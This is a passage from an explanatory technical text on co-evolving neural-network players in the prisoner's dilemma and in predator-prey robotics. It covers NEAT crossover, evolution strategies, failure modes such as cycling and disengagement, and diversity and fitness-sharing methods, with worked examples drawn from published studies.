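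- **Two CC units.** The child cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so it plays grim.
- **Two DD units.** The child cooperates only after mutual defection. Two such players alternate between defecting together and cooperating together, which earns them an average of 2 points a round. Their parents earned 3.

More hidden units can be ordered in more ways, so there are more ways for this to happen. Researchers call it the competing conventions problem. It is worse when networks also differ in size, because the same position in two lists may then refer to different connections.

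One solution is to leave out crossover, as Chong and colleagues did. Another, described in the textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, is to evolve each hidden unit in its own subpopulation. The program builds each network from one unit per subpopulation, and each unit receives the fitness of the networks it was part of. Since units breed only with candidates for the same place in the network, crossover cannot mix up their order.

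### How NEAT lines up the genes

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that keeps crossover and also lets networks grow. Its genotype is a list of connections. Each entry records which two units the connection joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and a historical marking, which is a number that shows when the connection first appeared in the population. The marking never changes as the connection passes from parent to child.

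Suppose every network starts with the three connections of the three-weight network, numbered 1 (from the opponent's last move), 2 (from the player's own last move) and 3 (from the constant). Evolution might then proceed as follows:

1. A mutation in one network inserts a hidden unit into connection 1. NEAT switches connection 1 off and adds connection 4, into the new unit, and connection 5, out of it. Connection 4 gets a weight of 1 and connection 5 gets the old weight, so that behavior changes as little as possible at first.
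2. A later mutation links the player's own last move to that hidden unit. This is connection 6.
3. In another network, a mutation inserts a hidden unit into connection 2, which adds connections 7 and 8.
4. The two networks become parents. NEAT matches their connections by number. Both have 1, 2 and 3, so the child gets each of these from either parent at random. All unmatched connections come from the parent with the higher fitness.

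The child therefore has the fitter parent's complete structure, with some weights from the other parent, so it cannot combine half of each parent's hidden units. If the parents are equally fit, the child inherits unmatched connections at random and may get some of its structure from each.

The markings record ancestry, not function. If two lineages separately evolve a unit that detects mutual defection, the unit's connections will normally have different numbers in each lineage, and NEAT will treat them as unrelated. However, identical structural changes that occur in the same generation get the same number.

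New structure usually lowers a network's fitness until its weights adjust. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, so that each network competes mainly within its own species, and uses fitness sharing to keep any one species from taking over the population.

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested whether NEAT could add hidden units when needed by giving it the exclusive-or problem, which is also the reason a single unit cannot play win-stay lose-shift. Starting without hidden units, NEAT solved it in all 100 runs, after 32 generations on average. But that test scored every network against the correct answers. In co-evolution, a network that plays win-stay lose-shift among error-free cooperators scores no better than one that plays tit for tat, so selection may never favor the extra unit.

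### How much crossover helps

Stanley and Miikkulainen also measured how much crossover helped NEAT on the task of balancing two poles on a moving cart. With crossover, NEAT tested an average of 3,600 networks before finding a solution, about a third fewer than the 5,557 it tested without crossover. Each average comes from 120 runs, all successful, and the difference was statistically significant.

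The other parts of NEAT mattered more. Without dividing the population into species, successful runs needed an average of 25,600 tests, and a quarter of all runs failed. With a fixed structure of ten hidden units, successful runs needed an average of 30,239 tests, and 80 percent of all runs failed.

The pole-balancing result shows that crossover can help when the program aligns the genes. We can't infer from it how much crossover would help in the prisoner's dilemma, where fitness depends on the other players and a new behavior can lose its value within a few generations. It is also not evidence for cutting and joining unaligned networks. For a small network of fixed size, a designer can sensibly start with mutation alone, then add crossover later and compare the results.

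### Evolution strategies

The methods so far keep some networks and delete others. The evolution strategies now common in machine learning keep one parent and move its weights a little at a time. The program makes many copies of the parent with small random changes and measures their fitness. It then shifts the parent toward the changes that did well and away from those that did badly. If copy i differs from the parent by δᵢ and has fitness Fᵢ, the estimated slope of fitness (the gradient) is

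g = average of (Fᵢ − mean fitness) · δᵢ / s²

where s is again the standard deviation of the changes. The parent's weights then move a short distance in the direction of g.

The sloppy tit for tat, the network with weights (1, 0, 0) whose output is a probability of cooperating, averages 2.25 points a round in a long match against an exact tit for tat. Raising its constant from 0 to 0.02 increases the expected score to 2.2646, and lowering it to −0.02 reduces the score to 2.2353. The formula gives a slope of about 0.73, so the parent's constant should go up, which makes the network cooperate more.

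In a 150-round match, chance alone typically moves the average score per round by about 0.14 points, roughly five times the difference between the two copies. The program therefore needs many copies and many matches for each step.

The method also needs a network whose behavior changes gradually. If the network cooperates whenever its total is above zero, copies of (1, 0, 0) with changes of around 0.02 all play exact tit for tat. They all get the same score against the same opponents, so the estimated slope is zero. Having the network output a probability of cooperating or a degree of cooperation avoids this problem.

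*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) applied an evolution strategy to two populations, predators and prey. In the simplest version, each side had a single parent. In each generation, the program made 40 altered copies of the parent, with s = 0.02, tested each copy against ten opponents, and then updated the parent with Adam, a standard optimizer that also uses earlier gradient estimates. According to the paper, this suits changing opponents because the parent keeps moving partly in directions that worked against earlier ones.

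Forty near-copies of one parent are poor training partners because they all play almost the same way. A genetic algorithm's population can supply varied opponents as well as parents, but an evolution strategy needs another source of varied opponents, which here was an archive.

### Settings from published runs

| Experiment | Players | Population | Kept each generation | How children differ | Opponents per player | Length of run |
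|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | Look-up tables | 30 | Best 15 | 5% chance of change per entry, no crossover | 30, including itself | 600 generations |
| Harper and colleagues | Neural networks, tables and state machines | 40 | Best 10 | 10% mutation rate, with crossover | A fixed collection of more than 170 | 500 generations |
| Stanley and Miikkulainen, robot duel | Neural networks that grow | Two of 256 | The best of each species with more than five members | Weight changes and new connections, with crossover for 75% of children | 12 | 500 generations |
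| *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* | Robots with neural networks | Two, each with one parent and 40 copies | The parent, after its update | Changes with s = 0.02 | 10 | 75 billion simulation steps |

Harper and colleagues' settings are a useful guide for small networks that play the prisoner's dilemma, although their runs were not co-evolution because the opponents did not evolve. Stanley and Miikkulainen found their settings by experiment and reported that moderate changes made little difference. Settings still need checking for each new game and encoding, as the step-size calculation suggests.

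### Two populations in a symmetric game

The robots in the duel had identical bodies and aims, so one population would have been enough. Stanley and Miikkulainen used two so that each could be tested against a small, varied set of strong opponents from the other. As a side effect, copies of a strategy never play each other, as in the trust game.

Suppose mutation turns two players in a population of twenty defectors into tit-for-tat players. If the population plays ten-round matches within itself, including self-play, each tit-for-tat player scores 222 and each defector 208, so tit for tat spreads. If the same two mutants appear in a population A that plays only against a population B of twenty defectors, they score 180 and the defectors in A score 200, so the mutants disappear, even though they would have done well against each other. Tit for tat can gain in A only if more than 1/17 of B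 plays it.

Cooperation may therefore take much longer to start. Suppose ten of the twenty players in each population are new children every generation, and each child has a 2 percent chance of being a tit-for-tat mutant. Two or more mutants will appear in a given population about once every 60 generations, but in both populations in the same generation only about once every 3,800.

Separating the populations also removes a natural limit on exploitation. When defectors spread through a single population of unconditional cooperators, they increasingly meet one another and their average score falls. If they spread through B while A is still all cooperators, every defector keeps earning 50 points a match until A changes.

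In some games, a single population and two separate populations evolve to different outcomes. In the game of chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Suppose it gives each player 0, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1, and the other payoffs stay at 5 and 3. A single population playing one-round games settles at two thirds defectors, where both moves earn the same. With two populations, this balance is unstable. If A has slightly more defectors than that, cooperating earns more in B, and the more B cooperates, the more defecting earns in A. Eventually all of A defects and all of B cooperates. Members of A then earn 5 points in every game against B, but two of them playing each other would each get 0.

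## How co-evolution fails and how to see it

All of these procedures select players by their results against current opponents, so selection can work as designed for hundreds of generations without producing better players. A population may cycle through the same strategies, lose a skill it no longer uses, converge on a single strategy or specialize in beating its current opponents. Its scores may also stop distinguishing between players. In the prisoner's dilemma, these problems can develop while every score stays the same.

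### How cooperation collapses

Suppose a population contains only tit for tat and always cooperate, and matches last ten rounds. Everyone cooperates and averages 30 points a match, so selection favors neither strategy. Their shares drift depending on which tied players the program happens to keep.

Now a mutation produces a player that always defects. It gets 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player. If x is the share of unconditional cooperators, its average is

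50x + 14(1 − x) = 14 + 36x

While defectors are rare, the other players still average about 30, so the defector spreads if 14 + 36x > 30, or x > 4/9. For matches of n rounds, the threshold is (n − 2)/(2n − 2). This never exceeds 1/2, so longer matches add little protection.

Drift can easily carry a small population past the threshold. If twenty players are replaced one at a time, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have a one in nine chance of growing to nine players, just over 4/9 of the population, before they die out. Mutation keeps supplying new unconditional cooperators, so one line is likely to reach nine eventually. Defectors that appear before then die out, but they delay the collapse while they last, because tit for tat scores 9 against them and always cooperate scores 0.

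The table shows average points per match in four example populations.

| Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Score of always cooperate | Score of always defect | Score of tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | rare | 80% | 30 | 21.2 | 30 |
| 50% | rare | 50% | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 12 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| 2% | 78% | 20% | 6.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 |

Defectors do best until they have nearly eliminated the unconditional cooperators. Tit for tat then outscores the defectors if it still makes up more than 1/17 of the population. It takes over, everyone cooperates again, and the drift resumes. If tit for tat has fallen below 1/17, the population stays with always defect.

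The recorded average score falls from 30 toward 10 and may later climb back. The fall can't be predicted from the scores, because they stay at 30 throughout the drift beforehand. Predicting it requires playing each member against a defector and counting how many retaliate.

### Cycling

The collapse and recovery of cooperation is one example of cycling. In many games, cycling can happen without drift because strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Watson and Pollack (2001) call this "intransitive superiority" and study it in an abstract setting in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*.

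The effect appears in a game where each player is a pair of numbers. A match compares two players in the position where their numbers are closer, and the player with the higher number there wins.

- (6, 2) beats (5, 5), because the first numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5.
- (3, 3) beats (6, 2), because the second numbers are closer and 3 is more than 2.
- (5, 5) beats (3, 3), because it is higher in both positions.

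A population that moves from (5, 5) to (6, 2) to (3, 3) beats its predecessor at each step, but both numbers end up lower than they started. It can then return to (5, 5) and repeat the cycle.

The clearest sign of cycling is that the same strategies return in the same order. Scores often swing too, but they can do that for other reasons.

### Why rising fitness proves nothing

A player's fitness can rise without any change in its behavior, as when unconditional cooperators spread and a player that always defects scores higher. Players can also improve without becoming fitter. If predators get better at chasing and prey get better at escaping, the share of prey caught may not change. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, therefore consider graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless" as a measure of progress.

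*Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), by Thomas Miconi, argues that much of the confusion comes from treating three kinds of progress as one:

- **Local progress** is better performance against current opponents.
- **Historical progress** is better performance against opponents from earlier generations.
- **Global progress** is better performance against all possible opponents.

Selection on current results directly rewards only local progress, which is improvement against current opponents. Historical progress, which is improvement against past opponents too, is stronger evidence of general skill, but it can still mislead. If one population has always played rock, an opponent that always plays paper beats every past member of that population but loses to the first one that plays scissors.

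A program can measure historical progress exactly by storing old opponents and playing the current agents against them. It can only estimate global progress, because it can't play every possible opponent. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends testing against opponents from separate evolutionary runs, and notes that matches against later generations of the same run also give some indication of global progress.

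### How to read the two standard plots

Both standard plots show the results of matches between champions, the best players of each generation. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the CIAO ("current individual against ancestral opponents") plot in 1995. It shows how each champion does against the opposing champions of its own and all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also includes opponents from later generations.

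Suppose populations A and B play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to the move that beats the other's current one. Each cell shows whether A's champion wins (W), draws (D) or loses (L). The numbers are generations.

| | B1 paper | B2 paper | B3 rock | B4 rock | B5 scissors | B6 scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 rock** | L | L | D | D | W | W |
| **A2 scissors** | W | W | L | L | D | D |
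| **A3 scissors** | W | W | L | L | D | D |
| **A4 paper** | D | D | W | W | L | L |
| **A5 paper** | D | D | W | W | L | L |
| **A6 rock** | L | L | D | D | W | W |

In the next table, both populations improve steadily. Champions of the same generation are evenly matched, and each champion beats every earlier opponent.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | D | L | L | L | L | L |
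| **A2** | W | D | L | L | L | L |
| **A3** | W | W | D | L | L | L |
| **A4** | W | W | W | D | L | L |
| **A5** | W | W | W | W | D | L |
| **A6** | W | W | W | W | W | D |

The CIAO plot for population A uses the cells on and below the diagonal, which runs from top left to bottom right. In the cycling run, A6 beats its two most recent opponents, draws with the two before them and loses to the oldest two. Over a longer run, such results form diagonal bands. In the progressing run, every result below the diagonal is a win. If the plot shows the margin of victory as a shade, the shade changes smoothly from recent opponents to older ones.

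The master tournament uses every result in the square. If a win counts 1 and a draw 1/2, every champion in the cycling run scores 3 out of 6, so there is no progress. In the progressing run, the scores rise from 0.5 for the first champion to 5.5 for the last.

The diagonal shows the results of the games the populations played as they evolved. In the cycling run, A alternates between losing and winning, while in the progressing run every game is a draw. A graph of current fitness would therefore show large gains in the cycling run, which makes no overall progress, and a flat line in the progressing run, which improves throughout.

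Real plots are rarely this clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform and ten were an irregular patchwork, which they call "tartan". None had regular diagonal bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation with two populations playing rock-paper-scissors for 256 generations.

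When the genotype was the probability of each move, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands. When the players were finite state machines, the populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern. In a third experiment, parents were chosen at random, so there was no selection, and the plot again had a tartan pattern.

A tartan plot therefore can't distinguish irregular cycling from random drift. A record of the champions' moves was more useful. In the irregular run, whenever population B's champion shifted to playing mostly rock, population A's champion later shifted to playing mostly paper. When parents were chosen at random, the shifts followed no such order.

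Large master tournaments also take a lot of computation. A full tournament for a run of 500 generations needs 250,000 matches between champions. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used only every tenth generation, which reduced this to 2,500 matches and made long-term patterns easier to see. They stress that even a complete table covers only one run's history, so it can't establish global progress.

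### Cycling in predator and prey robots

Nolfi and Floreano developed the master tournament to study their simulated predators and prey. During evolution, each robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations. They then ran the tournament, testing the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations. Averaged over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones. In the best run, performance rose for a while and then suddenly dropped.

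The robots' behavior explained why. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either stayed near a wall or kept moving fast. Each choice had a counter:

1. Chasing predators caught prey that stayed still.
2. Fast-moving prey outran the chasers.
3. Waiting predators caught fast-moving prey as it passed.
4. Prey that stayed still was safe from predators that waited, which made chasing worthwhile again.

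In the best run, prey adopted fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it after 15 generations, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. Predators began waiting in generation 10, stopped after 28 generations, and rediscovered it in generation 57. This history is better evidence of cycling than a patchwork plot alone because it shows which strategies recurred and why each replaced the last.

The prey usually switched strategies first, and the researchers suspected that its poor sensors were the cause. It could detect a predator only at close range and not from every direction, so it could not improve either strategy very far. When the researchers added a camera to the prey, both sides improved over the generations without any change to the selection procedure. Whether a run cycles can therefore depend on the players' sensors.

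Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, also ran the evolution on physical robots. Two populations of 20 evolved for 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. As in simulation, one side's fitness rose as the other's fell, but the run was long enough for only one such swing. The evidence that strategies return repeatedly comes from the simulations, where the swings appeared within 20 generations and neither side gained lasting dominance, even in runs of 500 generations.

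According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in cycles, while newer methods, most of which keep old opponents, can produce global progress in the long run.

### Forgetting

A population can lose a skill when its current opponents no longer require it. On the physical robots, the prey of generation 20 spun in place, and predators quickly found and approached it. The predators didn't need to avoid walls against this prey, and within a few generations they had lost the ability. The prey then went back to driving fast along the walls, and predators that missed it crashed.

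In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent is the drift from tit for tat to always cooperate. While nobody defects, the population loses its ability to retaliate.

Forgetting has occurred when a later champion loses to an old opponent that an earlier champion could beat. In the cycling example above, A2 beats B1 but A6 loses to it. Miconi and Channon looked for these reversals in their tables and noted that the ability to beat an old opponent can be lost briefly or permanently. Forgetting makes cycling possible, because an old strategy can succeed again once its opponents have lost their defense against it. Forgetting can also happen without cycling, if the old strategy never returns.

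### Disengagement

In disengagement, one population beats the other so completely that all members of each population get the same score, and selection can no longer favour better strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock give the example of evaders that find a hiding place no pursuer can discover. Every evader then scores 100 percent and every pursuer scores zero, however much their strategies differ. Both populations drift until a mutation happens to produce a pursuer that can find the hiding place or an evader that fails to hide.

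Selection can fail even before one side is unbeatable. Suppose one predator catches prey in 1 percent of its matches and the others never do. If each predator plays ten matches, the best one has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero, like the others.

How long disengagement lasts depends mostly on luck. In the rock-paper-scissors run with finite state machines, one population's champion was playing rock and the other's paper by generation 23. The losing side didn't find scissors until generation 37, although scissors is an obvious answer to paper. Mutations to the state machines tended to change behavior either drastically or not at all, which made the right change hard to find.

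Disengagement shows up as almost no difference in fitness within either population, with one side scoring near the maximum and the other near the minimum. Universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also removes these differences, but everyone scores 30 and neither side is losing. A graph of average fitness should therefore always include a measure of how much fitness varies within each population.

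### Convergence on one strategy

Selection removes variety by copying the best players, and chance removes it even when all players are equally good. Suppose twenty players all score the same, and in each generation the program keeps ten at random and copies each once. The chance that two players descend from different members of the original twenty then halves about every 13 generations and is below half a percent after 100. Mutation adds some variety back, but much of it is small changes to descendants of the same ancestor.

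Convergence on a strategy that did well against everyone would be welcome, but a population can also settle on a poor strategy or lose the opponents it needs to keep improving. For example, a population of defectors can stay that way because a lone tit-for-tat mutant has no one to cooperate with.

In a master tournament, convergence shows up as champions with nearly identical results. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube. In one run, from about generation 120, nearly all of one population's champions won and lost against much the same opponents. Two exceptions, from around generations 310 and 460, could beat a group of opponents that the others couldn't, but the champions sampled just after them lacked this ability. Players with similar results may still have different strategies, so comparing their behavior is useful too.

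### Overspecialization on current opponents

Selection can also favor a player that does very well against current opponents and badly against almost anyone else. Suppose everyone in a population plays tit for tat in ten-round matches. A mutant cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, whatever its opponent does. It scores 32 points against each tit-for-tat player, the most any strategy can score against them, while they score 30 against one another, so the mutant spreads. Against a player that always defects, it would score 1 point, compared with 9 for tit for tat.

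The mutant has this weakness because its opponents never tested what it would do after an early defection. The weakness did not come from a loss of variety in the mutant's own behavior, and it doesn't show in the mutant's fitness. The same can happen without co-evolution whenever the panel of opponents is too narrow, as it did with Axelrod's players that exploited one of eight fixed opponents.

In a master tournament, an overspecialized agent usually beats opponents from nearby generations and loses to older or later ones. But if the opponents changed little during the run, the agent may beat all of them. Then only unfamiliar opponents, such as those from a separate run, can reveal the problem.

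### Mutation rate and cooperation

A high mutation rate helps keep a population varied, but it can also destroy cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, tested this with 1,024 players on a grid. Each player had five genes, which set its probability of cooperating on the first move and after CC, CD, DC and DD. All five started at 0.5.

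In each time step, every player played one round with each of its eight neighbors. The program then removed a fixed proportion of players at random and replaced them with the offspring of others, favoring parents with high scores. In one version the parents had to be neighbors, and in the other they could come from anywhere on the grid. A mutation replaced a gene with a random number between 0 and 1. Each run lasted 500,000 steps.

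With neighboring parents and low rates of mutation and replacement, cooperation evolved. Averaged over 80 runs, the players cooperated 99 percent of the time after CC, 23 percent after CD, 32 percent after DC and 45 percent after DD. They maintained cooperation, usually retaliated when exploited, and often returned to cooperation after both had defected. Above a critical mutation rate, populations evolved toward defection instead. To locate the change, the researchers used

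m = (CC − DD) / (CC + DD)

where CC and DD are the shares of rounds that ended in mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A positive m means that mutual cooperation was more common.

Faster replacement had the same effect as more mutation. Two neighbors play about 50 rounds together on average if 1 percent of players are replaced in each step, but only about five if 10 percent are. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain both effects by predictability. Conditional cooperation is advantageous when a player is likely to keep meeting the kind of strategy it has adapted to, and mutation and replacement both make that less likely. When parents could come from anywhere, cooperation survived only at lower rates. Players who remembered two rounds instead of one could tolerate more mutation.

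When the researchers changed the mutation rate mid-run, the population soon moved from defection to cooperation, and it moved back when they restored the old rate. A population of defectors may therefore reflect the program's settings more than the game, and it makes sense to repeat such a run with less mutation before drawing conclusions.

The experiment also confirmed that unused responses drift. In cooperative populations, the gene for what to do after mutual defection drifted from its usual value, then returned when defectors invaded and the response mattered again.

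### Populations trained by gradients

These problems also occur without copying and mutation. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated 200,000 agents that played rock-paper-scissors in random pairs. After each game, every agent adjusted its probabilities of playing each move in the direction that would have raised its expected payoff. The agents eventually formed three groups, with one almost always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. A few agents kept switching to the move that beat the largest group, and each time this created a new largest group.

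When just two agents learned this way, they slowly spiraled away from the equilibrium, where each move has a probability of one third. The direction of improvement circles the equilibrium, so each straight step ends slightly farther from it. Agents that accounted for their opponent's next adjustment settled at the equilibrium, so cycling depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

The rules of rock-paper-scissors create a cycle, because each move beats one other and loses to the third. Moran and Pollack (2018), in *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models*, found related problems in a prisoner's dilemma where 1 percent of moves were mistakes. They represented a whole population with one neural network, which turned random inputs into strategies. Gradient training adjusted the network's weights so that these strategies earned more against other strategies from the same network. The available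 strategies were always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and the opposite of tit for tat, which reverses the opponent's last move.

When each random input had to produce a nearly pure strategy, the four strategies rose and fell in the order that a standard model of evolution predicted, without settling or repeating in a regular cycle. The swings grew larger over time and ended in long periods with little change. In some runs the population narrowed early to only tit for tat and its opposite.

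When the network could produce any mixture of the four strategies, the population moved steadily to always defect. The training signal alone would have reduced always cooperate much faster than tit for tat, but the same weights controlled both, so they declined together. By the time always cooperate was nearly gone, too little tit for tat was left to overtake always defect.

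## Adding diversity to the fitness score and to selection

Many of these failures begin when a population loses strategies it will need later. A designer can try to prevent this with a diversity term, which is any part of the fitness score or selection rule that favors strategies for being different or for beating opponents that few others beat. Different terms can preserve different kinds of variety, and some of that variety is useless. Chong and colleagues compared several diversity terms in the prisoner's dilemma and found that more diversity did not reliably produce better individual players.

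### Why the distance between weights misleads

The simplest measures of diversity compare genotypes. Chong and colleagues defined the distance between two look-up tables as the share of their 17 entries that differ, so two tables that differ only in the first move are 1/17 apart. A population's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of players. This measure can overstate how differently the players behave. In some of their populations, nearly all players defected throughout, and the tables differed mainly in entries that no match used.

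For two networks of the same size, the obvious equivalent is the Euclidean distance between their weights. The table shows that this distance is a poor measure of how differently the networks play. The last two rows use the nine-weight network for win-stay lose-shift.

| Change to the network | Distance between the weights | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) becomes (10, 0, 0) | 9 | None: both play tit for tat |
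| (0.5, 0.5, −0.98) becomes (0.5, 0.5, −1.03) | 0.05 | Grim becomes always defect |
| The two hidden units swap places | 4 | None |
| The output unit's constant changes from 1 to −1 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift becomes always defect |

A program that rewards distance between weights can therefore fill a population with copies of one strategy in different disguises.

Networks with different structures are harder still to compare, because many weights have no counterpart. *Prediction of neural network performance by phenotypic modeling* (2019) warns that genotype distances can be misleading for such networks. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) adds that comparing two structures exactly is impractical for large networks, since the problem is NP-hard in general. That paper instead compared networks by their larger modules, and evolution guided by this measure did about as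 well as evolution guided by differences in behavior.

### Measuring scores and behavior

A second measure uses only the fitness values. If p is the share of players with a particular fitness, the entropy is

entropy = −Σ p · ln p

where the sum covers every fitness value that occurs. In a population of 30, it ranges from 0, when all players score the same, to 3.4, when no two do. The earlier population of four tit-for-tat players, one unconditional cooperator and one defector has an entropy of 0.87. If the defector disappears, everyone ties and the entropy drops to 0, although two strategies remain. The opposite error occurs when players face random samples of opponents, because identical players then get different scores.

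The most direct measure is how often two players' moves differ when both are given the same list of histories. For strategies that use only the last round, the four histories CC, CD, DC and DD are enough. The table shows the share of these histories on which each pair's moves differ.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
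| **Always defect** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Tit for tat** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Grim** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) uses this kind of distance for networks, with one binary digit for each output. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures how often two networks choose different actions in the same states, and reports the distance between their weights separately. For a recurrent network, the list of inputs has to contain whole sequences of opponent moves.

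The distance between two strategies depends on the histories listed and their weights. In the table, grim is much closer to always defect than to always cooperate. But in a population where everyone cooperates, CC is the only history that occurs, and after CC grim cooperates too. If the designer weights histories by how often they occur, the distance there between grim and always cooperate falls to 0. This weighting better describes what the players currently do, but equal weights are better for detecting the hidden drift that precedes a collapse of cooperation.

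*Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* reports that the benefit of encouraging diversity in evolving robots depends on which behavioral distance the experimenter chooses. It proposes using several distances, either by averaging them or by switching among them at random during the run. Switching takes less computation than averaging.

Condensing all the pairwise distances into one number also loses information. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) proposes such a number for groups of agents and acknowledges this loss. Suppose one population has two unconditional cooperators and two defectors, while another has one cooperator, one defector, one tit-for-tat player and one player that does the opposite of its opponent's last move. The average distance between pairs is 0.67 in both populations, but the first contains two strategies and the second contains four, so the number of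 distinct behaviors is worth reporting as well.

### Sharing the credit for a win

Competitive fitness sharing gives more credit for wins that few others achieve. If N_j players in the population beat opponent j, a win over j is worth 1/N_j:

shared fitness of i = sum of 1/N_j over the opponents that i beats

A player who beats one opponent that nobody else beats scores 1. A player who beats two opponents, each beaten by four players in total, scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and so ranks lower. This protects a lone counter-strategy, such as the only predator that can catch a new kind of prey, while it is still losing most of its matches.

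Chong and colleagues found each N_j from a full tournament and then scored every player against a sample of five opponents. In one version, they chose all five at random. In the other, they chose only the first at random, and the program then repeatedly added the player whose table differed most from the tables of those already in the sample.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the method has the same weakness as any rule that counts wins. In the six-player population, only the defector wins any matches. If everyone plays everyone, the defector's shared fitness is 5 and every other player's is 0, although the defector has the lowest total payoff.

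A designer could share points instead of wins, so that each player's credit from an opponent is its fraction of all the points the population scored against that opponent. Tit for tat then gets 1.08, always cooperate 0.88 and always defect 0.81, the same order as before. Sharing changes little here because nearly every strategy scores some points against nearly every opponent.

### Rewarding the best reply to each opponent

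Implicit fitness sharing uses payoffs directly. The program picks one player as the target, draws a random sample of the others, and has each of them play the target. Only the sampled player with the highest payoff gains fitness, equal to that payoff. If several tie, they split it. The program repeats this a set number of times for each target. Chong and colleagues used samples of three and three repetitions.

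In the six-player population, suppose each player is the target once and the sample includes all the others.

- When the target is the unconditional cooperator, the defector does best and gets 50 points.
- When it is the defector, the four tit-for-tat players tie at 9 points and get 2.25 each.
- When it is a tit-for-tat player, the cooperator and the other three tit-for-tat players tie at 30 points and get 7.5 each.

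The totals are 50 for the defector, 30 for the cooperator and 24.75 for each tit-for-tat player, which reverses the ranking by total payoff. If the program now keeps the best three players, it keeps one of each kind instead of three tit-for-tat players.

A rare strategy's reward shrinks as the strategy spreads. Five defectors would split the 50 points from the cooperator and get 10 each. But a player needs to be best against only one kind of opponent, so the method favors specialists over players that come a close second against everyone. Small samples also make the scores noisy.

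### Treating each opponent as a separate objective

Adding up a player's results gives every result equal weight. Pareto selection instead compares players on each result separately. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every test opponent and better against at least one. The program first prefers the group of players that nobody dominates, called the Pareto front. It then sets these players aside, finds the front among the rest, and repeats.

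In ten-round games against always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, in that order, tit for tat scores (30, 9, 30) and always cooperate scores (30, 0, 30), so tit for tat dominates always cooperate. Always defect scores (50, 10, 14), which is better than tit for tat against the first two opponents and worse against the third, so neither dominates the other. Tit for tat and always defect are therefore both on the Pareto front, and always cooperate is in the second layer. When defectors are rare, always cooperate would have nearly as high a total score as tit for tat, but Pareto selection still ranks it lower as long as the test opponents include at least one defector.

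The choice of test opponents can matter in small populations. Chong and colleagues' formula leaves out the two players being compared. With only one player of each kind, always defect would dominate tit for tat, tit for tat would dominate always cooperate, and always cooperate would dominate always defect. The front would be empty because every player would be dominated by another.

The usual problem in large populations is that the Pareto front contains almost every player. If results against different opponents were unrelated and never tied, a given player would dominate another with probability 1/2^k, where k is the number of test opponents. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten opponents and about 1 in 270 million for 28. Real results are related, so dominance is more common, but Chong and colleagues note that the front can still include the entire population, which leaves no basis for selecting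 one player over another. Pareto selection also requires results for every pairing, and Stanley and Miikkulainen judged that this would have taken too long in their robot duel.

### Making the strongest players less fit

Reduced virulence is a remedy for disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), call the two populations hosts and parasites, and note that a natural parasite may do better if it doesn't kill its host too quickly. Their method gives the highest fitness to parasites that win often but not always. It first divides each parasite's score by the best score in that generation, so that the best has f = 1, and then computes

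f′ = 2f/v − f²/v²

where the virulence v lies between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest when f equals v.

| Score f, relative to the best | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1 the ranking doesn't change. At v = 0.75, if the best parasite beats everyone, a parasite that beats 75 percent of its opponents gets a fitness of 1.0 and the best gets only 0.89. When parasites sometimes lose, some hosts win and others don't, so selection can favor the better hosts.

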